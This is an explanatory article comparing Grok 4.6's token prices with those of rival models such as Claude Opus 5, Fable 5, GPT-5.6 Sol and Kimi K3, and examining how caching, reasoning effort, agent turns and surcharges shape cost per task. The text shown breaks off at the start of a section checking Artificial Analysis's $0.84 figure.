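# What Grok 4.6 costs: token prices and cost per task compared with rival models

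## Grok 4.6 and the claims about its cost

SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, released the large language model Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026. The company charges by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. The price is $2 per million tokens that a customer sends to the model and $6 per million that the model generates. The leading American rivals charged at least two and a half times as much. On the day of the release, a testing firm and an investor both published figures for how cheap Grok 4.6 was.

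The cost of a task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per million tokens. The number of tokens is hard to predict when the model runs as an agent, calling tools (a web search, say, or a command on a computer) and reading the results in a loop until it finishes the task. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), an analysis from a firm that sells data on private companies, describes an agent going through this loop dozens of times, re-reading a longer record on each pass and using still more tokens whenever it fails and retries. PitchBook concludes that the per-token price "says almost nothing about what a task costs". That is a bit strong, since a customer who keeps using the same model in the same way does save half if the price halves. But a model with a lower price per token than another can still cost more per task.

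People easily confuse token prices with cost per task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote on release day that Grok 4.6's token prices were at least 60 percent below those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Terzo (2026) repeated that comparison correctly in the body of the news article *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI*, but the summary at the top reads "60%+ lower cost than Claude Opus 5", which does not follow from token prices alone.

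### The release

SpaceXAI was called xAI until July 2026, when it changed its name in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Its previous model, Grok 4.5, was barely a month old in August and had the same headline price as Grok 4.6.

*Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) presents the new model as designed for long-running agents and more ambitious interactive and visual projects. The examples are jobs with many steps: researching a subject, analyzing information, making changes across a large body of code, and building a working application from a rough idea. Much of this is what the industry calls knowledge work, meaning office reports, spreadsheets and presentations. The model takes in text and images and returns text. Its intended use matters for cost because token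 counts are hardest to predict for long jobs with many steps.

On the first day, customers could use Grok 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor, and in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding tool. Both products included some usage, which SpaceXAI doubled for the first week. Customers could also connect their own software to the model through SpaceXAI's API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) or through the intermediaries OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare. Two days later, GitHub added the model to its coding assistant, Copilot, and SpaceX closed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to the newsletter The Signal. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also sells access to the model. The per-token prices apply to customers who buy through an API and pay for what they use.

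### What goes into a bill

Grok 4.6's list prices, meaning its published prices before any discount or surcharge, are $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Input tokens are everything sent to the model, including instructions, files, tool results and the conversation so far. Output tokens are the ones the model generates. If a customer sends a contract with a request to summarize it, 10,000 tokens in all, and gets back a 1,000-token answer, the input costs $0.02 and the output costs $0.006, for a total of $0.026. Most of this bill is for input, even though each output token costs three times as much, because there are ten times as many input tokens.

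If the customer then asks a second question about the same contract, its 10,000 tokens have to be sent to the model again. If the provider has processed them recently, it bills them as cached input, at a lower rate. In SpaceXAI's price list, *grok-4.6*, that rate is $0.50 per million tokens, so processing the contract again costs half a cent, down from two cents the first time.

Output tokens include the reasoning a model generates before it answers. If Grok 4.6 generates 4,000 tokens of reasoning and then the 1,000-token summary, the customer pays for 5,000 output tokens, and the total cost rises from $0.026 to $0.05. Customers can partly control this through a setting called reasoning effort, which governs how much a model reasons before and between actions. SpaceXAI offers low, medium, high and extra high for Grok 4.6, with high as the default. Some rivals go up to a level called max,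 so "Fable 5 Max" means Claude Fable 5 running at that level.

A model's effort setting can change a bill more than a large difference in list price would. CursorBench, a set of scored coding tasks from the company that makes the Cursor editor, lists a score and an average cost per task for each model and effort level. Cursor takes the tasks from real sessions in its editor. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one that consists of a pasted error report and the single word "fix". In version 4.0, a later edition than the one in use in August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.0 percent at high effort for $3.97 a task and 57.8 percent at max effort for $13.43 a task, with the same list price in both runs.

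An agent incurs this kind of cost on every turn, which is one pass through its loop in which the model reads its context and acts once. Ten turns the size of the contract example would cost $0.26 without caching, and real turns tend to grow because the results of each are added to the input of the next. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office tasks, while Claude Opus 5 took about 103. The number and size of turns depend partly on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, manages its context and runs the loop. Cursor and Grok Build each contain a harness. The same model at the same list price can therefore cost more in one product than in another.

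Benchmarks report cost per task as the average bill for one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A business would care more about the cost per accepted result, which is total spending, including failed attempts and checking, divided by the number of results good enough to use. If a customer has ten contracts summarized at $0.026 each and two of the summaries are unusable, the customer has spent $0.26 on eight good ones, or a little over three cents apiece. That excludes the wages of whoever checked all ten summaries, which would be far more than the tokens cost.

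Artificial Analysis compares models using its Intelligence Index, a composite score over several benchmarks, nine at the time of the release. The benchmarks change between versions of the index, so scores and costs from different versions can't be compared. In August, Grok 4.6 had a score of 61 and a cost of $0.84 per task, while a later version of Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* page lists it at 31 and $4.68.

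The firm also plots score against cost per task and draws a line through the models on the Pareto frontier. A model is on that frontier if no other model is at least as good on both score and cost and better on one of them. The programmer Simon Willison describes one of these charts, on which a small model called DeepSeek V4 Flash is on the line with a score of 50 at roughly $0.028 per task. Grok 4.6 scored eleven points more and cost thirty times as much. Both can be on the frontier because neither beats the other on both measures, so being on it doesn't show a buyer whether the extra points are worth the extra cost.

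### The rivals of that month

The claims about Grok 4.6 compare it with four other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Intelligence Index, 63. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, scored 62 and was the most expensive of the group per token, at $10 for input and $50 for output. It beat Grok 4.6 on seven of the ten benchmarks in SpaceXAI's own table and trailed it on the other three. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, scored 61, the same as Grok 4.6. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored slightly lower.

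Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) had also compared a model's cost with Fable 5's. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Fable 5 on another Artificial Analysis index, for coding agents, at less than half the cost.

### Three claims

Terzo quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4.6 is "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". Musk did not say how he weighed the three, so there is little in the claim to test. Three other statements from the same day are specific enough to check.

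The simplest claim about Grok 4.6's cost is SpaceXAI's published price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Customers can hold the company to these terms and check them against an invoice, without running an experiment. The announcement says that pricing "starts at" these figures, and the full price list has higher rates for very long requests and for a faster variant of the model.

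Artificial Analysis, which tests many companies' models on the same set of benchmarks, measured Grok 4.6's cost at $0.84 per task on the Intelligence Index. Its headline interpreted that figure as "standout agentic performance at lower cost". In the text below the headline, the firm reported more exactly that Grok 4.6 cost the same per task as Kimi K3 and scored slightly higher, which put it on the Pareto frontier. It attributed the result to both the low list price and "reasonable token efficiency", which concerns the amount of text the model uses.

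The boldest figure came from Gavin Baker, managing partner and chief investment officer of the investment firm Atreides Management. Baker follows SpaceX closely and discussed its stock market listing in June on a podcast, Bg2 Pod's *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check* (2026). On release day he wrote on X, in a post that Terzo reproduces, that Grok 4.6 offers "roughly the same performance as Fable 5 Max at an 85% discount". He gave the saving as 80 percent on input tokens and 88 percent on output tokens, and called the model "Pareto dominant", which would mean it is at least as good as Fable 5 on both performance and cost and better on one of them.

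Baker's post combines a judgment about performance with a calculation about price. The 80 and 88 percent figures are differences between two companies' list prices, and the 85 percent figure falls between them. None of the three measures the cost of completing a task.

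## Reading the price list

SpaceXAI publishes two sets of rates for Grok 4.6, depending on the length of the prompt, meaning all the input in one request. Below 200,000 tokens, input costs $2, cached input $0.50 and output $6. From 200,000 tokens up, the rates double to $4, $1 and $12. The doubled rates apply to every token in the request, including the output and the first 200,000 tokens of input.

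Nineteen contracts of 10,000 tokens each, sent in one request, cost $0.38 in input. Adding a twentieth raises that to $0.80, because it doubles the rate for the whole request. Splitting the twenty into two requests of ten costs $0.40. That is easy for a customer who sends documents by hand but harder with an agent, because its input grows on every turn and each turn past the threshold is charged at double the rate. Grok 4.6 accepts up to 500,000 tokens per request, so the doubled rates apply to more than half of that range.

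SpaceXAI also sells a fast variant of the model at twice the price, $4 for input and $12 for output. OpenAI doubles its rates for fast processing too.

### Extra charges and discounts

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to many companies' models, charges SpaceXAI's own rates only if the customer lets AWS process requests in any of its regions worldwide. Customers who keep their requests within one region, or within one part of the world, pay 10 percent more, or $2.20 for input, $0.55 for cached input and $6.60 for output. AWS offers those restricted options for Grok 4.6 only in the United States, so a company that has to keep its data in Europe can't use the model through Bedrock. Anthropic also charges 10 percent more for processing only in the United States.

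Bedrock also has a slower tier, Flex, at half the standard rates, and a faster one, Priority, at 1.75 times the standard rates. With worldwide processing, Grok 4.6 costs $1 and $3 on Flex and $3.50 and $10.50 on Priority. Flex suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarizing an archive overnight.

Anthropic and OpenAI both give a 50 percent discount on batches of requests that they process later. In May, before Grok 4.6 existed, SpaceXAI's batch discount varied by model, and models not listed for a discount got none. Its price list for Grok 4.6 has no batch rate. With the batch discount, Claude Opus 5 costs $2.50 for input, not far above Grok 4.6's ordinary $2, and $12.50 for output, about twice Grok's price.

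The default reasoning effort is low on Bedrock and high at SpaceXAI. If a customer moves a program from SpaceXAI to Bedrock without setting the effort, the bill will probably fall even though the price per token is the same, and the answers may get worse.

Some tools cost extra. In a marketplace listing from May, AWS listed SpaceXAI's charges as $5 per 1,000 web searches and $5 per 1,000 code runs. If those charges still held in August, one search cost half a cent, as much as 10,000 tokens of cached input. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the tokens in the results, and Moonshot charges $4, according to Kimi's *API pricing*. SpaceXAI charged only for the tokens when customers connected tools from elsewhere.

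### The change from Grok 4.5

Grok 4.6 has the same headline price as Grok 4.5, but cached input costs more. The rate rose by two thirds, from the $0.30 per million tokens listed on SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5* page to $0.50.

LLM Reference (2026), a site that tracks model prices, recorded $0.50 per million tokens for Grok 4.5's cached input on 8 July, the day of its release. SpaceXAI may have later cut the rate to $0.30 and then returned to $0.50 for Grok 4.6. A customer who switched from the $0.30 rate still paid more for the same tokens. For an agent whose tokens are 90 percent cached input, 8 percent other input and 2 percent output, the average price rises by a third, from $0.55 to $0.73 per million, even though the headline price is unchanged.

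### Rivals' rates in August

The rates below are in dollars per million tokens and apply to prompts short enough to avoid a surcharge. "Fresh input" is input that the provider has not recently processed. Some providers charge a "cache write" rate instead of the fresh input rate when they process tokens and store them for reuse.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Cache write | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
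| Grok 4.6 | 2.00 | 0.50 | none listed | 6.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 12.50 or 20.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 6.25 or 10.00 | 25.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, until 20 August | 5.00 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | 4.00 | 0.40 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 0.30 | none listed | 15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.20 |

The Claude rates come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on 31 August, and the Kimi K3 rates come from Moonshot's Kimi price page. Sol has two rows because OpenAI cut its price nine days after Grok 4.6 came out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) dates the cut to 21 August and describes it as a promotion lasting until at least 21 November. The earlier Sol rates follow from OpenAI's June announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI had already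 cut the price of Luna, the smallest and cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80 percent on 30 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

Grok 4.6 is cheaper than every model in the table except Luna on fresh input and output. Its cached input costs $0.50, the same as Opus 5's and more than Kimi K3's or, after the cut, Sol's. This is because SpaceXAI discounts cached input by 75 percent, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot discount theirs by 90 percent. Anthropic discounts Fable 5.1 even more, and its rate card lists that model's cached input at $0.25, half of Grok 4.6's rate.

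Cache-writing charges favor Grok 4.6. Anthropic charges 25 percent more than its fresh input rate to store tokens for five minutes and twice the fresh rate to store them for an hour. On Opus 5, a 10,000-token contract costs 6.25 cents to process and store for five minutes, and half a cent each time the model reads it again within that time. On Grok 4.6, the first reading costs two cents and each later one costs half a cent. After ten further readings, the input has cost 11.25 cents on Opus 5 and seven cents on Grok 4.6, a saving of 38 percent. After fifty, the saving falls to 14 percent, because each further reading adds the same amount to both bills.

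Long prompts change the comparison again. Anthropic charges the same rates for Fable 5 and Opus 5 at any prompt length, as Kimi does for K3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists a surcharge that starts above 272,000 input tokens, a higher threshold than Grok's. It doubles the input rates and multiplies the output rate by 1.5 for the whole request. At 250,000 tokens, Grok 4.6's rate for fresh input is higher than Kimi K3's ($4 against $3), and its rate for cached input is twice Opus 5's. Its output is still cheaper than that of Kimi K3 or Opus 5.

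### One price for a mix of tokens

With three or four rates per model, it is hard to say how much cheaper one model is than another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* deals with this by calculating a blended price, which assumes that out of every ten tokens, seven are cached input, two are fresh input and one is output. For Grok 4.6:

0.7 × $0.50 + 0.2 × $2 + 0.1 × $6 = $0.35 + $0.40 + $0.60 = $1.35 per million tokens

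For Claude Fable 5:

0.7 × $1 + 0.2 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $0.70 + $2 + $5 = $7.70 per million tokens

On this measure Grok 4.6 is 82 percent cheaper than Fable 5. Output makes up $5 of Fable 5's $7.70, though it is only a tenth of the tokens, so the result depends heavily on how much output the formula assumes.

One output token in ten is a high share for an agent. When Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 on a later version of its Intelligence Index, the model used 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens, so output was less than 2 percent of the total. The table below repeats the calculation for a mix closer to that one, with 90 percent cached input, 8 percent fresh input and 2 percent output. The 90 percent is an assumption, chosen because agents often reread the same material. The last column covers work such as drafting long texts from short instructions, with no caching and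 equal amounts of input and output. All figures are in dollars per million tokens and exclude cache-writing charges.

| Model | 70% cached, 20% fresh, 10% output | 90% cached, 8% fresh, 2% output | 50% fresh, 50% output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 4.00 |
| Grok 4.6, prompts of 200,000 tokens or more | 2.70 | 1.46 | 8.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.70 | 2.70 | 30.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.85 | 1.35 | 15.00 |
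| GPT-5.6 Sol, until 20 August | 4.35 | 1.45 | 17.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | 3.08 | 1.08 | 12.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.31 | 0.81 | 9.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

Grok 4.6 is 73 percent cheaper than Opus 5 when half the tokens are output, 65 percent cheaper on Artificial Analysis's mix and 46 percent cheaper when 90 percent of the tokens are cached. Across the same mixes, its saving over Kimi K3 falls from 56 percent to 10 percent. When 95 percent of the tokens are cached input, 4 percent fresh input and 1 percent output, Kimi K3 is cheaper, at 56 cents per million tokens against Grok's 62.

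The row for long prompts is the least favorable to Grok 4.6. At 90 percent cached input, the model costs $1.46 per million tokens, more than Opus 5 at $1.35 and much more than Kimi K3. An agent whose prompts mostly exceed 200,000 tokens could be cheaper to run on Opus 5 even if both models used the same number of tokens. Cache-writing charges would narrow or reverse the difference. If Opus 5 stored all of its fresh input for five minutes, its average price would rise to $1.45.

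Baker's figures of 80 and 88 percent leave out cached input, on which Grok 4.6 is only 50 percent cheaper than Fable 5. With 90 percent of the tokens cached, the overall saving is still 73 percent, but Grok's prices compare more favorably with Fable 5's than with any other rival's. Luna is far cheaper than the other models in every column, though the price list doesn't show whether it is good enough for the work.

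### What the rates leave out

The amount of text in a million tokens varies between companies. Each model splits text into tokens with its own software, called a tokenizer, and Artificial Analysis notes that prices generally refer to the model's own tokens. If one model's tokenizer splits a contract into 10,000 tokens and another's splits it into 12,000, processing the contract with the second model costs 20 percent more at the same list price.

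The published rate for cached input doesn't show how often a customer will get it. OpenAI promises to store tokens for at least 30 minutes, while Anthropic lets customers choose between five minutes and an hour. If a person takes a long break mid-conversation, the provider may charge the full input rate for the conversation so far when they ask their next question. The full rate is four times the cached rate on Grok 4.6 and ten times on Opus 5. To estimate actual bills, Artificial Analysis measures each model's typical cache hit rate, as its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains.

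### Whether the price covers the cost

A low price could mean that SpaceXAI runs its model cheaply, or that it sells access at a loss to win customers. SpaceX's quarterly results show whether its AI business as a whole makes money, but that business includes much more than Grok.

The segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, according to *spacex s1 analysis*, the investor Tunguz's summary of the document SpaceX filed before its stock market listing. He attributes the loss to building data centers and training Grok. Training is a separate expense from serving (running the finished model for customers), so a company can earn more from each request than it spends answering it and still lose billions training the next model.

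The segment had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). It had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but positive adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) of $1.15 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it. For an AI company, that equipment includes the chips that run its models, so adjusted EBITDA leaves out a large part of the cost of serving a model.

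Much of the segment's revenue comes from renting out computers. SiliconANGLE attributes $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion to new cloud contracts. A single customer accounted for 19.5 percent of all SpaceX's revenue that quarter, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* infers that it was Anthropic. If so, one of Grok's main competitors was also one of SpaceX's largest sources of income. The quarter ended on 30 June, before Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6 was on sale.

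The third quarter, which ended on 30 September, included seven weeks of Grok 4.6. Revenue in the AI segment, by then renamed Super Intelligence, nearly tripled to $7.56 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Grok, the social network X, and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google as parts of the segment, but gives no operating result for it. SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion, of which its internet business, mostly Starlink, earned $2.37 billion. That leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together, so the AI segment may have made an operating profit. Even if it did, the profit could have come from leasing computing capacity.

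The segment's capital spending that quarter was $16.44 billion, more than twice its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Most of that is presumably for future capacity, so it doesn't measure what Grok 4.6 cost to serve in August. None of these figures isolates what customers paid for Grok's tokens or what those tokens cost to produce, so they can't show whether the revenue covered the cost.

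Price changes are also weak evidence about costs. Axios reported that OpenAI's July cuts came at a time of cheap Chinese models and growing customer interest in price. OpenAI's 80 percent cut to Luna's price may reflect a large drop in the cost of serving the model, or OpenAI may have accepted a smaller margin to keep price-conscious customers.

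## From token prices to the cost of one task

To get the bill for one attempt at a task, multiply the number of tokens of each kind by the price of that kind, and add up the results over every turn:

cost of an attempt = sum over all turns of (fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price)

If the model answers a question in one turn, the sum has only one set of terms and usually no cached input. Anthropic's charge for storing tokens in the cache counts as a higher price for fresh input.

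### Why input grows faster than turns

An agent's harness sends the whole context to the model again on every turn. Suppose the context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a turn as the model writes and its tools return results. The model reads 20,000 tokens on the first turn and 118,000 on the fiftieth. The total is 3.45 million input tokens over fifty turns and 11.9 million over a hundred, about 3.4 times as many for twice the turns.

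For any number of turns n, the total is:

input = n × starting context + growth per turn × n × (n − 1) / 2

When the number of turns doubles, the tokens from rereading the original 20,000 also double, while those from rereading everything added since roughly quadruple. Rereading the added text accounts for 2.45 million of the 3.45 million tokens at fifty turns and 9.9 million of the 11.9 million at a hundred.

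In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues measured how many tokens coding agents use. They ran agents based on eight models four times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a code question that a model answers in one turn. Most of the extra tokens were input tokens.

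### A worked example

The same imaginary agent can illustrate how this affects a bill, though the numbers don't come from a measured run of Grok 4.6 or any rival. On each turn, the model writes 500 output tokens and a tool returns 1,500 tokens, which together make up the growth of 2,000. The example assumes perfect caching, so the customer pays the fresh rate the first time the model reads a token and the cached rate after that. Over fifty turns, the agent uses 118,000 tokens of fresh input, 3.332 million of cached input and 25,000 of output.

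At Grok 4.6's rates:

0.118 × $2 + 3.332 × $0.50 + 0.025 × $6 = $0.236 + $1.666 + $0.15 = $2.05

At $5, $0.50 and $25, which are Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 5:

0.118 × $5 + 3.332 × $0.50 + 0.025 × $25 = $0.59 + $1.666 + $0.625 = $2.88

Grok 4.6 saves only 29 percent here because cached input, which costs the same on both models, makes up 81 percent of its bill. Caching all the fresh input on Opus 5 for five minutes, at $6.25 per million tokens, would raise the Opus 5 bill to $3.03 and Grok's saving to 32 percent.

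A hundred turns cost $8.18 at the higher rates and would cost $6.58 at Grok's ordinary rates. But the context reaches 200,000 tokens on turn 91, so SpaceXAI's doubled rates apply to the last ten turns. This adds $1.10, which brings Grok's bill to $7.68 and reduces its saving from 20 percent to 6 percent.

| Illustrative run | At Grok 4.6's rates | At $5, $0.50 and $25 | Saving with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
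| 50 turns, perfect caching | $2.05 | $2.88 | 29% |
| 50 turns, 90% of input cached | $2.39 | $3.90 | 39% |
| 50 turns, no caching | $7.05 | $17.88 | 61% |
| 100 turns, perfect caching | $7.68 | $8.18 | 6% |

All of these comparisons assume that both models take the same number of turns. If one model finishes in fifty turns at Grok's rates and the other takes a hundred at the higher rates, the bills are $2.05 and $8.18. Only 83 cents of the $6.13 difference comes from the prices, and the other $5.30 from the extra turns. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 took about twice as many turns as Grok 4.6 on AA-Briefcase.

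Rereading also adds to the cost of output. If the model writes a token on the first of fifty turns and it stays in the context, SpaceXAI bills it once as output, once as fresh input and 48 times as cached input. A million such tokens cost $6 + $2 + $24 = $32, compared with $25 + $5 + $24 = $54 at the higher rates. Grok 4.6's output price is 76 percent lower, but the total cost of these tokens over the whole run is 41 percent lower.

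### Whether input or output costs more

Input cost more than output when Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.6, based on the firm's counts of 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens. Even if every input token qualified for the cached rate, the input would cost $2,275 and the output $479, or 17 percent of the total. With 90 percent of the input cached, output would be 14 percent. The firm had earlier written, when comparing the model's output price with that of GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of Grok 4.6's release, that output price "dominates cost in reasoning-heavy workloads".

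Those counts come from a later version of the Intelligence Index, which relies heavily on long agent tasks. In August, according to Artificial Analysis, the index still included exam-style question sets such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Their prompts are short, so output probably made up a larger share of the cost then.

The split also depends on which model's rates apply. At Sol's release-day rates, the same tokens would cost $2,275 for cached input and $2,397 for output, so output would be slightly more than half. An output token cost 60 times as much as a cached input token on Sol, compared with 50 times on Opus 5 and only 12 times on Grok 4.6. If all the input is cached, output makes up most of a Grok bill only when the model generates more than one token for every 12 input tokens, compared with one for every 60 on Sol. Artificial Analysis's remark is therefore closer to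 the truth at Sol's prices than at Grok's.

The remark does hold for Grok on work with short prompts and long answers or reasoning. A math problem might have 200 tokens of input and need 10,000 tokens of reasoning. On Grok 4.6, the input would cost 0.04 cents and the output 6 cents. Drafting a long document from brief instructions is similar. An agent that reads many files over many turns is the opposite case.

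*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five problems from SWE-bench Verified. Output was 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51.1 percent of the spending, and 96.3 percent of the input was cached. If Grok 4.6 used the same tokens, output would be about 23 percent of its bill and cached input about 67 percent. To spend less on this agent, a Kimi K3 customer should therefore look first at how much the model writes, and a Grok customer at how much cached input it rereads.

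Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that cached input was the largest expense at every stage of the work, from planning to final checks. In one run they followed turn by turn, the cost of cached input rose steadily, while the total cost jumped when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote something long.

### Other reasons for different bills

Reasoning effort is one of the biggest reasons bills differ when token prices are the same. In Smékal's runs, average spending rose from 11.7 cents at low effort to 56.1 cents at max. The agent solved four of the five problems in at least 98 percent of runs across all effort levels, so extra reasoning can't have improved those results much.

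More reasoning can improve results on harder work. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that more reasoning raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 14.6 percentage points, for about $0.90 more per attempt. Gemini 4 Argon, which already succeeded most of the time, gained 2.3 points for $1.30 more. Costs rose because the models wrote more on each turn and took more turns, each of which meant rereading the context.

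When a request doesn't specify an effort level, the model uses its default, which varies between models. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, found that the GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default for Claude Fable 5. A comparison of two models "at default settings" may therefore compare different amounts of reasoning.

Moon also gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty competition math problems, running each one five times with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out. High is the documented default, so the two versions should have cost about the same. Calls cost 8.0 cents with the setting specified and 7.0 cents without it, a difference of 1.0 cent (95 percent interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents). There was no detectable difference in accuracy.

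The tokenizer also affects the cost of a task. Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, and the new one may split the same text into up to 35 percent more tokens. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) calls this an implicit 35 percent price increase. If the full 35 percent applied to every token in the worked example, the bill would rise from $2.88 to $3.89 with no change in the list price. But 35 percent is the upper limit, and a newer model may also need less text to finish a task.

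The 35 percent figure compares two Claude tokenizers, so buyers can't use it to compare Claude with Grok. Measured costs avoid this problem. Artificial Analysis uses each provider's reported token counts where available, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and those counts already reflect the provider's tokenizer.

In a cache miss, the provider processes old input again and charges the full rate for it. A miss costs more on a model with a larger caching discount. In the worked example, a miss on the fiftieth turn adds about 17 cents at Grok's rates and 52 cents at the higher rates. If the cache fails on every turn, the bill becomes 3.4 times as large at Grok's rates and 6.2 times as large at the higher rates. Poor caching therefore raises both bills but makes Grok cheaper by comparison.

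The harness affects different models differently. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* compares a basic harness with one that gives the model more assistance. The assistive harness made three weaker models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, cheaper and more successful. Four stronger models became less successful at about the same cost. A buyer who tests two models in one harness can't assume that the cost difference will be the same in another.

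The cost of a task also depends on the customer's instructions. Smékal wrote detailed specifications for five software problems and then removed parts of them, so the agent had to work out the missing details itself. Cutting a specification down to a short account of what the user needed raised spending by 29.7 percent on average, and by 115 percent on one of the problems.

The cost of a task varies between runs even when nothing else changes. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. A single trial of each model is therefore weak evidence about which one costs less.

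### When the cheaper model costs more

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, tested how often a model with a lower list price costs more to use. In the first version, from March, they ran eight models on nine sets of questions in subjects such as math, science and programming. They ranked the models by list price (input plus output) and then by the actual cost of running each question set. In 55 of 252 comparisons between two models, or 21.8 percent, the model with the lower list price cost more.

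Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78 percent below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but running it on all nine sets cost $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. On one math problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 output tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash generated 12,335 and cost about two and a half times as much.

Most of the reversals came from reasoning tokens. When the researchers recalculated the bills without charging for those tokens, and changed nothing else, the average number of reversals per set of questions fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs of models.

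In the study's most dramatic example, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions despite a lower list price. That comparison is less informative because the researchers had left extended reasoning off for Haiku. In the largest example they highlight where both models reasoned, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2. The study also doesn't adjust costs for correct answers, so a model that cost more may have answered more questions correctly.

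The March version used no caching and no agents. In a May revision, Chen and colleagues expanded the test to 12 tasks, including some for agents, and the share of reversals rose to 32 percent. They attributed the reversals to differences in both reasoning and the number of turns. On the same query, one model could take ten times as many turns as another.

A smaller test shows how extra turns produce such a result. *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Rendon Arango, 2026) describes how the software company Tessl chose a model for its code-review product. Tessl ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on ten proposed code changes in the same harness. All three open-weight models had cheaper tokens than Terra, but their costs per review were 0.4, 1.7 and 2.8 times Terra's.

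The most expensive of the three cost 2.8 times as much as Terra, although it would have cost only 0.37 times as much for the same tokens. Its token use, valued at Terra's prices, was 7.6 times as high (0.37 × 7.6 = 2.8). It took 156 turns per review, 3.7 times Terra's 42, and processed 5 million input tokens, about eight times Terra's 0.6 million. Input therefore grew faster than turns, as in the worked example.

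Tessl had a commercial reason to publish the comparison. It also ran each model only once per code change in each test condition, so the exact multiples could easily change in a larger test. The token counts still show that a low list price was misleading about the cost of this particular job.

Earlier studies also found large differences in how many tokens models use. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. It listed Grok 4, an older SpaceXAI model, among the closed models that used fewer tokens. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

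The models kept roughly the same order when Bai and colleagues looked only at the 230 problems that every model solved, so harder problems don't explain that gap. The models that used the most tokens opened and edited more files, and about half of those actions repeated earlier ones on the same file.

Extra token use could cancel Grok 4.6's lower price, but the amount needed depends on the task. On a short question that needs long reasoning, Grok would cost more than Opus 5 only if it generated more than four times as many output tokens. In the worked example, Grok would cost more if it took 62 turns and Opus 5 took 50. Chen and colleagues found differences larger than both of these between models on the same query.

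## Checking the figure of $0.84 per task

Artificial Analysis calculates a model's cost per task by multiplying the token counts the provider reports for each benchmark by the list prices, including any charge for cache writes. It uses either the developer's own API prices or the median price across all companies that sell the model.

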